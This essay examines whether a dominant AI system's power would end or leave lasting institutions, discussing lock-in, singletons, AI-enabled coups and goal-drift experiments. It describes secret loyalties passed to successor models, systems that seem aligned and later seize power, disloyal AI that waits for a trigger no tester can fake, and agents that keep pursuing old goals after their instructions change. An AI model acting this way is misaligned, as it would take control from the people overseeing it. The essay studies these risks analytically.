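# Would a dominant AI system's power be temporary, or would it leave lasting institutions?

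## What does it mean for an AI system's power to end or to leave a legacy?

A dominant AI system is an AI system, or a group of people acting through one, that no rival can defeat or overrule within its domain, which might be a single country, one branch of law or the whole world. No such system exists. Philosophers and AI researchers have discussed the possibility since the early 2000s, and some of them think such an order could last for millions of years. Past rulers all lost their power, though many left behind legal codes, roads and religions that people kept using long after they had to. Whether a power ends is therefore a separate question from whether its effects end, and the answers could differ for AI, as they have for empires.

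### Who would hold the power

An AI system could hold power itself, or people could hold power through it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, deals mainly with people who rule through AI. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to obey them, civil servants to run the offices, and workers to produce something to tax. AI systems that outdo human experts could take over those jobs, and leaders could build them to obey one person, who would then need hardly anyone's cooperation. This would take AI far more capable than anything available when the report appeared. A person would still decide the aims of such a regime, whereas no person could overrule an AI system that held power itself.

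Any claim that power has ended has to specify whose power it was, because power that people hold through AI systems can pass to the systems themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers plotters who seize a state with AI systems that only appear to share their aims, and concludes that such a coup might well succeed for a time, until the systems take power for themselves. The plotters' power would then be over, but the population might notice very little on the day it happened, since the same drones would patrol the same streets.

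*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced on one another. A dominant AI system need not be a singleton, because its domain can be much smaller than the world.

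Bostrom's definition of a singleton doesn't require it to be permanent. He wrote that one "might be perpetually stable", depending on whether surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could keep internal challengers from emerging. An agency that can fend off every threat now could later lose that ability or give it up.

### Control, and how it could end

Control is the present ability to make decisions and enforce them. An exiled king may have a strong claim to the throne but no control, even while his old laws still govern land sales in the country he fled.

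A dominant AI system could lose control in at least five ways:

- Rivals could defeat it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, an essay on how long institutions run by human-level AI could last, recall that Hitler's intended thousand-year Reich fell after twelve years, when Germany lost the war.
- Someone with access to the machines could shut it down.
- It could hand its powers over voluntarily, to people or to another institution.
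- A newer system could replace it.
- It could decay from within. An AI system that stores its values as people seem to, spread over many habits of thought, might find them shifting as it learns.

The categories overlap. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. They list this under foreign intervention, but it would fit just as well under internal decay. An AI order might also be weakened by comparison with outside societies, even if no outside army could do the same damage.

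Replacement is hard to classify because a newer system that takes over the old one's goals and weapons may continue the same order, much as a new king continues a dynasty. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which the head of an AI company orders its AI systems to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation, which then does the same for the one after. Better systems keep replacing older ones, but he stays in control because each new system is loyal to him.

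A successor is a body that takes over the property, staff, functions or rules of a power that has ended. It can repeal the rules it inherits, even if it chooses to keep them all. If a new system cannot depart from the old one's orders, or if the same people still command both, the old power continues through the new system.

### A treaty run by a machine

Suppose the world's states agree to ban a class of weapons, but none trusts the others to police the ban, so they give the job to an AI system called the Administrator. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss a similar arrangement in theory, suggesting that rivals might jointly design and arm AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. The Administrator inspects laboratories, tracks shipments, settles disputes and can disable an offender's factories with its own forces. It has no say over schools, taxes or borders, so it is dominant within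 the treaty's domain but is not a singleton.

After fifty years, technicians switch the Administrator off. If the signatories could have done this at any time, it was never dominant over them. So suppose also that the treaty fixed the date in advance, and that the Administrator could have prevented the shutdown but allowed it. Whether anyone could build a system that reliably allows its own shutdown is a hard design question.

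Much is still in place the next morning. Treaty courts sit in dozens of cities, with human judges and half a century of case law. Ports everywhere run inspection software that the Administrator wrote, and several thousand officials know how to do their jobs because it trained them. Most people alive have never lived without the ban. They consider work on the banned weapons shameful, they report odd shipments without being told to, and many of them tend to expect a machine to settle disputes between states.

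An institutional legacy consists of the laws, offices, organisations, standards or infrastructure that still operate after the power that made them has lost control. The Administrator's institutional legacy is the courts, the software and the inspectors' offices. A normative legacy consists of the beliefs, values and habits that people keep after the power that spread them has lost control. Here, it is the shame, the reporting and the expectation. The officials belong to both legacies, since their posts are institutional and their convictions about the work are normative. If the signatories set up a human secretariat to pay the judges and run the inspections, that secretariat is the Administrator's successor.

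Either legacy could survive without the other. The courts might keep issuing judgments that everybody ignores, or the states might close the courts to save money and find that their own engineers still refuse to build the weapons.

The software that the Administrator leaves behind may be a legacy or a continuation of its control. It is a legacy if port officials can read the inspection rules and have the authority to change them, even if they never do. If the software keeps blocking shipments and locks out anyone who tries to alter it, the Administrator's control has continued even though technicians closed its headquarters. Bostrom described a machine singleton that would enforce a few background conditions and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life, so an empty headquarters would be weak evidence that an AI system's power had ended. A better test is whether people can change a rule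 when they try to.

Thirty years after the shutdown, there could be one of three outcomes. Control may have ended and left little behind, because the judges went unpaid, the software stopped working and several states rebuilt the weapons. Control may have ended while institutions or norms remain, so that the courts still sit or the taboo still holds, although no one could force people to comply. Or control may have continued, because the shutdown failed, was staged, or removed one machine and left another enforcing the same orders. Telling the first outcome from the second takes judgement, since even one surviving customs form is strictly an institutional legacy, though a trivial one.

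### Two meanings of lock-in

People who worry about permanent AI rule often speak of "lock-in", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), used the word for a time when key aspects of a civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change". To apply his definition, one has to ask who might want to change the state of affairs and whether they could.

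Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject a definition of lock-in based on who is able to change things, because it is often hard to say whose abilities should count and what options they have, especially for beings designed to dislike certain changes. An AI system might have every physical means of rewriting a law but be designed never to do so, which makes it unclear whether it can change the law. They define lock-in by probabilities instead. A feature of the future is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of outcomes has any non-trivial chance afterwards. The probabilities are those that an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course, while still being unable to predict things like the weather.

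To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that before the treaty this observer gives four long-run arrangements for the banned weapons a 25 per cent chance each: enforcement by courts, an armed standoff between blocs, policing by one leading state, and no restraint. A year after the shutdown, the observer gives the courts 97 per cent and the other three 1 per cent each. Nobody rules over the signatories any more, and they could vote to abolish the courts next spring. On Ord's definition the matter looks open, because the people able to change the arrangement are easy to name and nothing prevents them from doing so. On the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, the Administrator's fifty years locked in enforcement by courts, even though its power is gone.

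A defender of Ord could reply that a vote nobody will ever call hardly counts as an ability. That may be right, but it reopens the argument over what counts as an ability, which the probabilistic definition was meant to avoid.

This kind of lock-in does not require a ruler. One of the essay's examples is human extinction. Another is a future in which many independent groups send out space colonists in different directions, after which no one could ever coordinate them again. That dispersal narrows the future and also permanently rules out a singleton. A ruler can also hold power without causing lock-in. If the observer still gives each of the four arrangements a 25 per cent chance after the shutdown, the Administrator held control for half a century without locking anything in.

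A legacy also differs from lock-in. Treaty courts that survive for three centuries and then close would be an impressive legacy, but they might not affect the long run at all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most concerned about the values of all powerful actors being locked in for at least millions of years. Recorded history covers only a few thousand years, so it can show which legacies survived and for how long, but lock-in over millions of years can only be inferred.

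Their definition has problems too. The observer is imaginary, so any actual claim of lock-in rests on someone's estimate. They also concede that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled view of people who have thought hard and remain willing to change their minds. The figure could be the same 97 per cent whether signatories keep the treaty courts after decades of open argument or because they cannot imagine an alternative. The probabilistic definition is still the more useful of the two for judging what a vanished power leaves behind, because it can be applied after no one is in charge.

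### Where AI systems stand at the end of 2026

No AI system is dominant in December 2026. Developers can measure how much of their own work they delegate to AI, which bears on power because an organisation that needs fewer people has fewer who can refuse an order. The fullest figures come from one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People still direct that work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's AI agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time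 waiting for human input. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated for eleven weeks and found human researchers in control, although the company's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, according to the filing quoted in Zinner's (2026) *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Its chief executive,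 Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that no AI system could so far produce the next model by itself, though one might before long, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He wants a law that could make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next, while two members of Congress want to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

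## Why might an AI-run order never lose power?

The argument that an AI-run order could last forever concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), not the systems of 2026. *AGI and Lock-in* defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman limit their argument to AI of roughly human ability, because they understand it better than superintelligence and think it would be enough to make such an order possible.

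"AGI and Lock-In" makes three claims about a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI). People could preserve a complicated set of values indefinitely, without losing any detail. With enough investment, they could build an institution out of AGI systems that faithfully pursued those values until something outside stopped it or the values themselves required it to stop. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and armed it against outside threats, it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions.

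Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution is feasible, but they do not claim that anyone will build one. They spend only a few of their roughly forty pages on whether anyone would want to. A reader can therefore accept their whole argument and still think permanent rule unlikely.

### Storing values in minds

Founders have always struggled to leave instructions for situations they did not foresee. The Bible still gives its writers influence over the world, but nobody can ask them about gene editing, and it does not record enough of their views for anyone to work out what they would say.

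Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose to store values in whole minds instead. If scientists learned to emulate a human brain on a computer, later generations could ask an emulation of the founder. Failing that, an AGI could question the founders at length about awkward cases until it understood what they wanted and why. Suppose the states in the weapons treaty had stored such a mind before they switched on the Administrator, and a century later a laboratory found a way to treat a disease that would also help to make the banned weapon. The treaty's text would not cover this, but a stored mind that knew what the signatories feared could rule on it.

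A stored mind is a very large file, and hardware sometimes corrupts data. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and take the majority value for each digit. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong before the next check, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong about 3 times in 10,000 with three copies, and about once in 100,000 with five. The chance of error falls exponentially as the number of copies increases, and error-correcting codes do the same job with much less storage.

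Errors could also build up when a mind runs a long computation. A similar remedy is to split the work into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware, and pass on the most common result. A computation of *w* operations then needs resources proportional to *w* log *w*, so the overhead grows slowly. If the work grows from a million operations to a trillion, the resources needed grow about two million times, compared with a million times without correction.

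All this assumes that errors occur independently. A meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside it, so the institution would also need to keep copies in many distant places and replace any that were lost or damaged. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Natural catastrophes on that scale are rare, and they threaten people mainly by throwing up enough dust to block out the sun for a few years. Machines with another source of energy could survive until the dust settled. The sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few billion years, so the institution would have to leave before then.

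Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this part of their case solid. They make an exception for some values, such as a commitment to never locking anything in, which nobody could lock in without contradiction.

### Keeping the machines loyal

Error correction protects an AI against faulty chips, but it doesn't stop an AI that works perfectly from coming to different conclusions. *AGI and Lock-in* is less confident about this second problem.

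The institution would first need AGI systems that shared its goals. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, a difficulty researchers call the "alignment problem". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face an easier version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, and they would not have to outperform disloyal ones, because the institution could ban those. It could therefore use slow and expensive methods to check its systems. Their values would not have to match the founders' exactly. A system that enforced a weapons ban could decide a few odd cases differently from its makers and still stop every serious violation. They think people could probably solve this version with enough time and money. If people deploy AGI widely without solving it, the researchers expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, and they leave open whether those systems' rule would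 be stable.

A loyal AI system's values might shift as it learns. The main proposed safeguard is to keep an untouched copy of the original system. When a difficult decision comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy, whose values have had no time to drift, tells it what it needs to know, and asks for its judgement.

The briefing is the weak point, because after ten thousand years there would be a great deal to explain, and a different summary might produce a different verdict. The institution would therefore start many copies, give each the evidence in a different order, let them argue with one another, and decide by majority vote. Some copies could advise on how to brief the rest. Systems that need long experience to do their jobs would be supervised by copies with less experience, which might not understand every decision but could block a disastrous one.

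Majority voting among copies of an AI protects well against random drift. If each of 101 copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of drifting, a majority will almost never drift. But copies of one mind are likely to share its weaknesses. If an argument can persuade one copy, it may persuade all 101, and they would then all vote the same way.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that if some idea reliably turned the AI copies against the original values, the institution could train simple filters to recognise the idea and keep it from them. It could also halt philosophy, or even all technological and social change, so that no new kind of dilemma arose. Values that would not withstand scrutiny could then survive because the institution prevented it. That might work, but an institution that stopped technology too early could never leave Earth. The researchers also acknowledge that institutions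 that did pursue philosophy might all end up with similar values. If so, preserving a wide range of values would require giving up philosophy.

Testing could also miss a disloyal system, even if the institution put copies of it through thousands of simulated crises, because the system might wait for a signal that no tester could fake. One such signal is the two prime factors of an enormous number, which anyone can check by multiplying but nobody can find in a reasonable time. The proposed answers are to supervise a system whenever it meets a kind of input that no test could include, and to read its internal computations directly, though it is uncertain how readable those computations will be.

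Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman know of no particular, credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. The rest of the argument depends on this claim, which they hold with only modest confidence.

### Holding off rivals

The last part of the argument starts from an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could build enough loyal AGI systems to far outnumber the people and disloyal systems in its domain, so watching everyone would take few of its resources. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might need to prevent only weapons of mass destruction, a rival of similar strength, and unauthorised departures to unclaimed parts of space. People could otherwise live much as they liked.

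An AI-run order might have to interfere more than that. If certain ideas could corrupt its machines, it would have to stop people from inventing or spreading them. If it relied on an older kind of AI because that kind had steadier goals, it would have to stop anyone from building better AI. Permanent rule with little interference therefore depends on the machines being hard to corrupt, which is the less certain part of the case.

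The researchers also call this step solid, with exceptions for alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and any physical event that disrupts the whole universe. In the models they rely on, first contact with aliens is billions of years away. They are most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years, because an institution could achieve it by stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they think the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

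These arguments apply only to an institution that is already dominant. They don't explain how it would become dominant.

### Four ways in which regimes have fallen

An obvious objection is that no past empire lasted anything like a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply by asking what brought past governments down and whether those causes would still apply. They discuss four and do not claim that the list is complete.

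Foreigners have overthrown many states. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also force change without a war. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no outsiders to overthrow it or force it to change. The three researchers claim only that people could set one up if enough of the world wanted it, and that its absence so far proves little because the technology to run one is fairly recent.

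Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors may want something else. AGI systems would not age, and with copies in many places they could survive accidents and assassinations.

New technology has changed what people believe and who has power. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. New technology would stop causing such changes at "technological maturity", the point at which people have invented every major technology. It might stop mattering sooner, because no invention is likely to help a powerless group overtake an institution with unlimited loyal machines. But technology could still force such an institution to make a hard choice. For example, an institution that wants to keep power, obey its population and leave people's beliefs alone could not do all three if a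 new means of communication led the population to want a different government.

Rebellion is the remaining way an AI-run order could lose power. But a regime staffed by loyal machines would have no human soldiers or officials who could join a coup or ignore one. An uprising would therefore face all of the regime's forces, and it would fail if they were strong enough.

The arguments that an AI-run order could overcome the four causes are not equally strong. Copying AI systems is almost enough to deal with death. Preventing foreign intervention depends on a world government, and preventing rebellion depends on reliably loyal machines. People who expect AI orders to decay or face new competitors dispute these assumptions. Still, the arguments weaken the inference from "every empire fell" to "every order must fall", because an emperor could not copy his generals or reset them to an earlier state.

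### Succession with and without ageing

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession decides how long a totalitarian state lasts. In highlights from his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), posted on the economics site Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. The same party stayed in power both times, but its new leaders wanted different things.

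Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes cannot simply shield their future leaders from the foreign comparisons that led Soviet party members to lose faith, because the regimes would then fall dangerously behind freer countries. He concludes that the main dangers are any technology that helps solve the problem of succession and any political movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries for successors to see.

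Authoritarian leaders who did not age would rule for an average of four years longer, on top of about twelve, according to an estimate by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University. He described the estimate in the interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). Sandberg fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a statistical method, to databases of past political leaders to estimate how much a leader's age affects the chance of losing power at any given time. He then modelled a world in which authoritarian leaders did not age, because an end to ageing looks like the simplest solution to the problem of succession.

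Stopping ageing would extend dictators' rule only slightly, because few of them die of natural causes. Sandberg found that a new dictator is in great danger at first, becomes safer after removing competitors, and then faces a slowly rising risk, only part of which comes from age. Most lose power to ambitious people around them. Wiblin and Harris report that Caplan, by contrast, gave an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still rule Russia today if he had not aged.

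The two estimates can be reconciled, because Sandberg's is an average over many dictators and Stalin was unusually secure. An average gain of four years could mean four more years for every dictator, or two hundred more for 2 per cent of them and none for the rest. The risk of permanent rule depends on rare cases like that 2 per cent. Sandberg's estimate also assumes that ageless dictators still have colleagues who could overthrow them. A ruler who replaced those colleagues with loyal machines would remove the main cause of dictators' falls in Sandberg's data, so the four-year figure does not cover that case.

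### Constitutions that machines enforce

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that human extinction is not the only way people's actions now could affect the very long-term future. He says history has been turbulent because people die, cannot choose their descendants' values, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes, and that AGI could change all of this within a few decades.

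MacAskill's clearest example is a constitution. A dominant state trains an AGI to understand the document and to aim to enforce it. The state gives this AGI the means to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police machine to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. The state also stores copies of the AGI in several places. As the working systems learn and change, the state reloads the original AGI to check that they still follow the text. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

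Two countries could bind each other to a treaty in the same way, without any world ruler. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police machines obeyed the treaty, which would require much better methods for understanding how AI systems work internally than anyone has now. The Administrator was a treaty of this type with an end date. If a treaty had no end date, signatories that later changed their minds would face machines, including their own, built to enforce the original terms.

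MacAskill also expects that most future minds will be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule over people who sincerely approved of him, without needing secret police. The test of whether people can change a rule when they try would not work, because nobody would try. Even without a dictator, a generation that designed its children to share its morals might end moral progress, if such progress depends on younger people seeing things afresh.

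An order could also last without a supreme power if territory were much easier to hold than to conquer, a condition military theorists call "defence-dominance". Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. If defenders still had the advantage once all major technologies existed, borders might never move again. MacAskill thinks this could happen between star systems, where whoever arrived first would keep what they claimed. This is the most speculative of his mechanisms, since nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage at such distances.

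### From possible to likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give reasons people might choose permanence. Some rulers have wanted it. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one, but Egyptians gradually went back to the others after his death. People with better motives might also want a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation. The researchers think getting rival powers to agree would be a bigger obstacle than cost, though an enforcer like the Administrator could make agreement easier. They also acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they could not change later.

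Another argument is statistical. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At one chance in a thousand per year, for example, the probability of having entered one is about 63 per cent after a thousand years. The argument is valid, but it assumes that such states exist.

Rapid technological progress could lead rulers to create a lasting order even if they cared only about their own lifetimes. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours. Leaders who faced one such crisis after another might build surveillance and automated enforcement to get through them, and then find that making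 these systems last much longer took little extra effort.

Few people have estimated how likely this is. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that the estimate involved a good deal of guesswork.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. If the future's value depended on three coin tosses with equal stakes, and one took place before 2100, a third of the variance would then be gone, whichever way the coin landed. He attributes most of the reduction to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as one country gaining lasting supremacy. The figure is his own judgement, and it isn't a one-in-three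 chance of permanent dictatorship, because it covers much more than rule by a dominant AI system.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could make its power permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they will keep power for ten years. They use those ten years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks the founders of the United States may have achieved it, if a country with a recognisable version of their values shapes the order that follows AGI.

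He gives no failure rate, so suppose the order has a 5 per cent chance of falling in each period. If it survives *n* periods, it will have lasted 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years. Twenty periods total about 10.5 million years, and the chance of surviving them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The table compares this with two cases in which the chance of falling shrinks each period.

| Periods survived | Years in power | Chance of survival if each period's risk is 5% | If the risk is 5% divided by the period's number | If the risk starts at 5% and halves each period |
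|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 310 | 77% | 89% | 91% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 60% | 86% | 90% |
| 15 | 327,670 | 46% | 85% | 90% |
| 20 | 10,485,750 | 36% | 83% | 90% |

The chance of ruling for ten million years is as high as 36 per cent almost entirely because each period is twice as long as the one before. An order with a 5 per cent risk in every decade would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. When the periods double, the same 5 per cent is spread over more and more time, so the yearly risk falls from about 0.5 per cent in the first decade to about one in a hundred million in the twentieth period. The example therefore assumes that the rulers can keep halving the yearly risk, which is most of what a sceptic would want them to prove.

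The result also depends heavily on the invented 5 per cent. At 1 per cent per period, the order has an 82 per cent chance of surviving twenty periods. At 20 per cent, that chance falls to about 1 per cent.

However small the risk per period, an order that faces the same risk in every period will eventually fall. To have any chance of lasting for ever, its risks must shrink fast enough that they add up to a finite total. Let *p*ₙ be the chance that the order falls in period *n*, given that it has survived until then. Its chance of surviving every period is

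(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

Since 1 − *p* is never greater than e⁻ᵖ, this product is at most e raised to the power −(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …). If the sum of the risks grows without limit, the chance of surviving for ever is therefore zero. If the sum is finite, then from some period onwards the remaining risks add up to a number *s* less than 1, and the order has at least a 1 − *s* chance of surviving all of them. Its overall chance of surviving for ever is then above zero, provided no single period brings certain failure.

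An AI-run order has a chance of lasting for ever only if its risk of falling shrinks quickly enough from one period to the next. If the risk is 5 per cent divided by the period's number, it falls to 2.5 per cent, 1.67 per cent, 1.25 per cent and so on towards zero, but the risks add up without limit, so the order must eventually fall. If the risk instead starts at 5 per cent and halves each period, the risks add up to only 10 per cent, and the order has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

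Lasting for ever is a stricter standard than anyone needs, though. With a constant risk of 0.1 per cent per period, the order is certain to end eventually, yet it has a 96 per cent chance of lasting more than a trillion years. For any period that matters to people, the important question is whether the yearly risk would keep halving. The risk from hardware failures might, because each extra copy makes a total loss much less likely. But extra copies don't protect against an argument that persuades all of them at once, and nobody has shown that this risk would shrink with time.

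## Why might a dominant AI lose power after all?

Critics of the permanence argument doubt that an AI-run order could keep reducing its risk of falling. The economist Robin Hanson has raised several of the main objections. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that an immortal ruler could still change its values or fail to dominate anyone. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, even though bacteria compete all the time.

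### Values that change with learning

Some people hope that an AGI would store its values separately from the rest of its mind, so that it could learn anything about the world without changing what it wants. Hanson calls this "value modularity" and thinks there are many good reasons to doubt it. If AGI did work this way, an institution could preserve the AI's values fairly easily by copying them and protecting them with error correction. Otherwise, any new fact or skill might alter what the AI wants.

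Most of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* already allows for Hanson's doubt. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose resetting AI systems to stored copies because learning might change their values. If Hanson is right, the simplest way to keep an AI's values stable won't work, but the more laborious methods have to be judged separately.

An AI could also lose power through a disastrous mistake, even if its values never changed. Suppose every copy of the Administrator still wants to enforce the weapons ban but accepts a flawed proof that a new scanner detects all banned weapons. The copies vote to dismiss the human inspectors, several states secretly rebuild their arsenals, and one of those states destroys the Administrator.

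### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have tested whether current language-model agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them act, keep a goal over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage investments for a fictional company. Each agent's standing instructions told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails then pushed it towards the other goal. An agent instructed to cut emissions might receive a message from a pension fund that badly needed higher returns, but no message directly ordered it to change its goal.

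The researchers compared what each agent bought under pressure with what it bought without pressure. An agent that spent 80 per cent of its budget on suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure had a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Instructions to pursue one goal and completely ignore the other greatly reduced drift in every model.

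In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profits until the fund met a target, then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after only 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 quarters, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. The agents seemed to be continuing the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although the evidence for this was only suggestive. The length of the text was probably not the main cause, because meaningless filler of the same length usually produced much less drift.

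In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters in any of the newer models they tried on the basic test. They then had newer models take over the fund from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted while running it for 30 quarters, and showed them its full record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the different trading tests.

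This is a problem for the plan to consult fresh copies of an original AI, because a fresh copy needs a briefing. If the briefing includes the record of a system that has drifted, the copy may continue the drift. The risk seems to depend on the task, though. When Menon and colleagues had agents sort patients in a simulated emergency room, putting those with insurance first, most of the models recovered from a bad predecessor's record. The researchers suspect this was because sorting a queue is simpler than trading shares. If so, recovery would presumably be even harder when the task is governing a country.

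Past behaviour can also stop an AI from changing when it should. In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote an agent's instructions partway through, replacing the profit goal with the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. A government run by such systems might keep enforcing an old policy after its rulers had abandoned it.

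An agent's trained values may also affect which way it drifts. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on programming tasks where their instructions conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The agents readily dropped instructions that went against those values, but resisted pressure to abandon the values themselves. They tended to break more rules over time. Comments in the code could trigger this rule-breaking, so an attacker who could edit the code might invent a security problem to make an agent ignore its orders. Arike and colleagues noticed something similar in their trading experiment, where messages worked best if they appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest. Rivals might use an AI ruler's values against it in the same way.

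None of these experiments measures how stable a ruling AI would be. The goals in the trading experiments came from written instructions, whereas an institution meant to last would probably train its goals into its machines. The coding results hint that trained values hold better than instructions, but the evidence is limited and comes from three models. Even the longest trading runs covered less than twenty simulated years, and developers have since released stronger models. The experiments do show that an AI can pass one test of loyalty almost perfectly yet fail when it inherits someone else's work.

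### Rot

An institution's software could become useless even if it were copied perfectly. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that programmers keep adding features to large programs and adapting them to new machines and customers. Each change tends to make separate parts depend on each other, which makes the next change harder. Programmers can delay the problem by reorganising the code, but they almost always end up replacing the program. Hanson sees a similar process in legal systems, which grow more complicated until someone simplifies them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. He thinks empires probably decay in this way too, and cites research that found premodern states became more fragile with age.

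Error correction would not prevent this kind of decay, because it only protects a program from changes to its own code, and the decay comes largely from changes in the world around it. The Administrator's inspection software could run for a thousand years without a fault and still miss weapons that people had learned to make at home. An institution could try to stop the world from changing, or it could have AI systems periodically rewrite its software from scratch, which they might do far more cheaply than human programmers. But each rewrite would be a kind of succession, and the institution would have to make sure that the new system had the same goals as the old one.

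Hanson's evidence about firms is mixed. Older firms grow more slowly, but their hazard rate, the chance that a surviving firm ends in the next year, seems to stay roughly constant as they age. This counts against Hanson's idea that firms rot, since a rotting firm should become more likely to fail as it gets older. It also counts against the expectation that an AI-run order would last for millions of years, because such an order would need a hazard rate that keeps falling.

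Firms also face competitors. Customers can leave a slow old company for a better one, but nobody can emigrate from a world government. Hanson acknowledges that a government without outside competitors would find it easier to suppress dissent and entrench itself. Such a government might therefore govern worse and worse without losing power. Hanson ends his essay by asking which kinds of systems rot and whether a simpler design would help, but he does not estimate how long a rotting world government could last.

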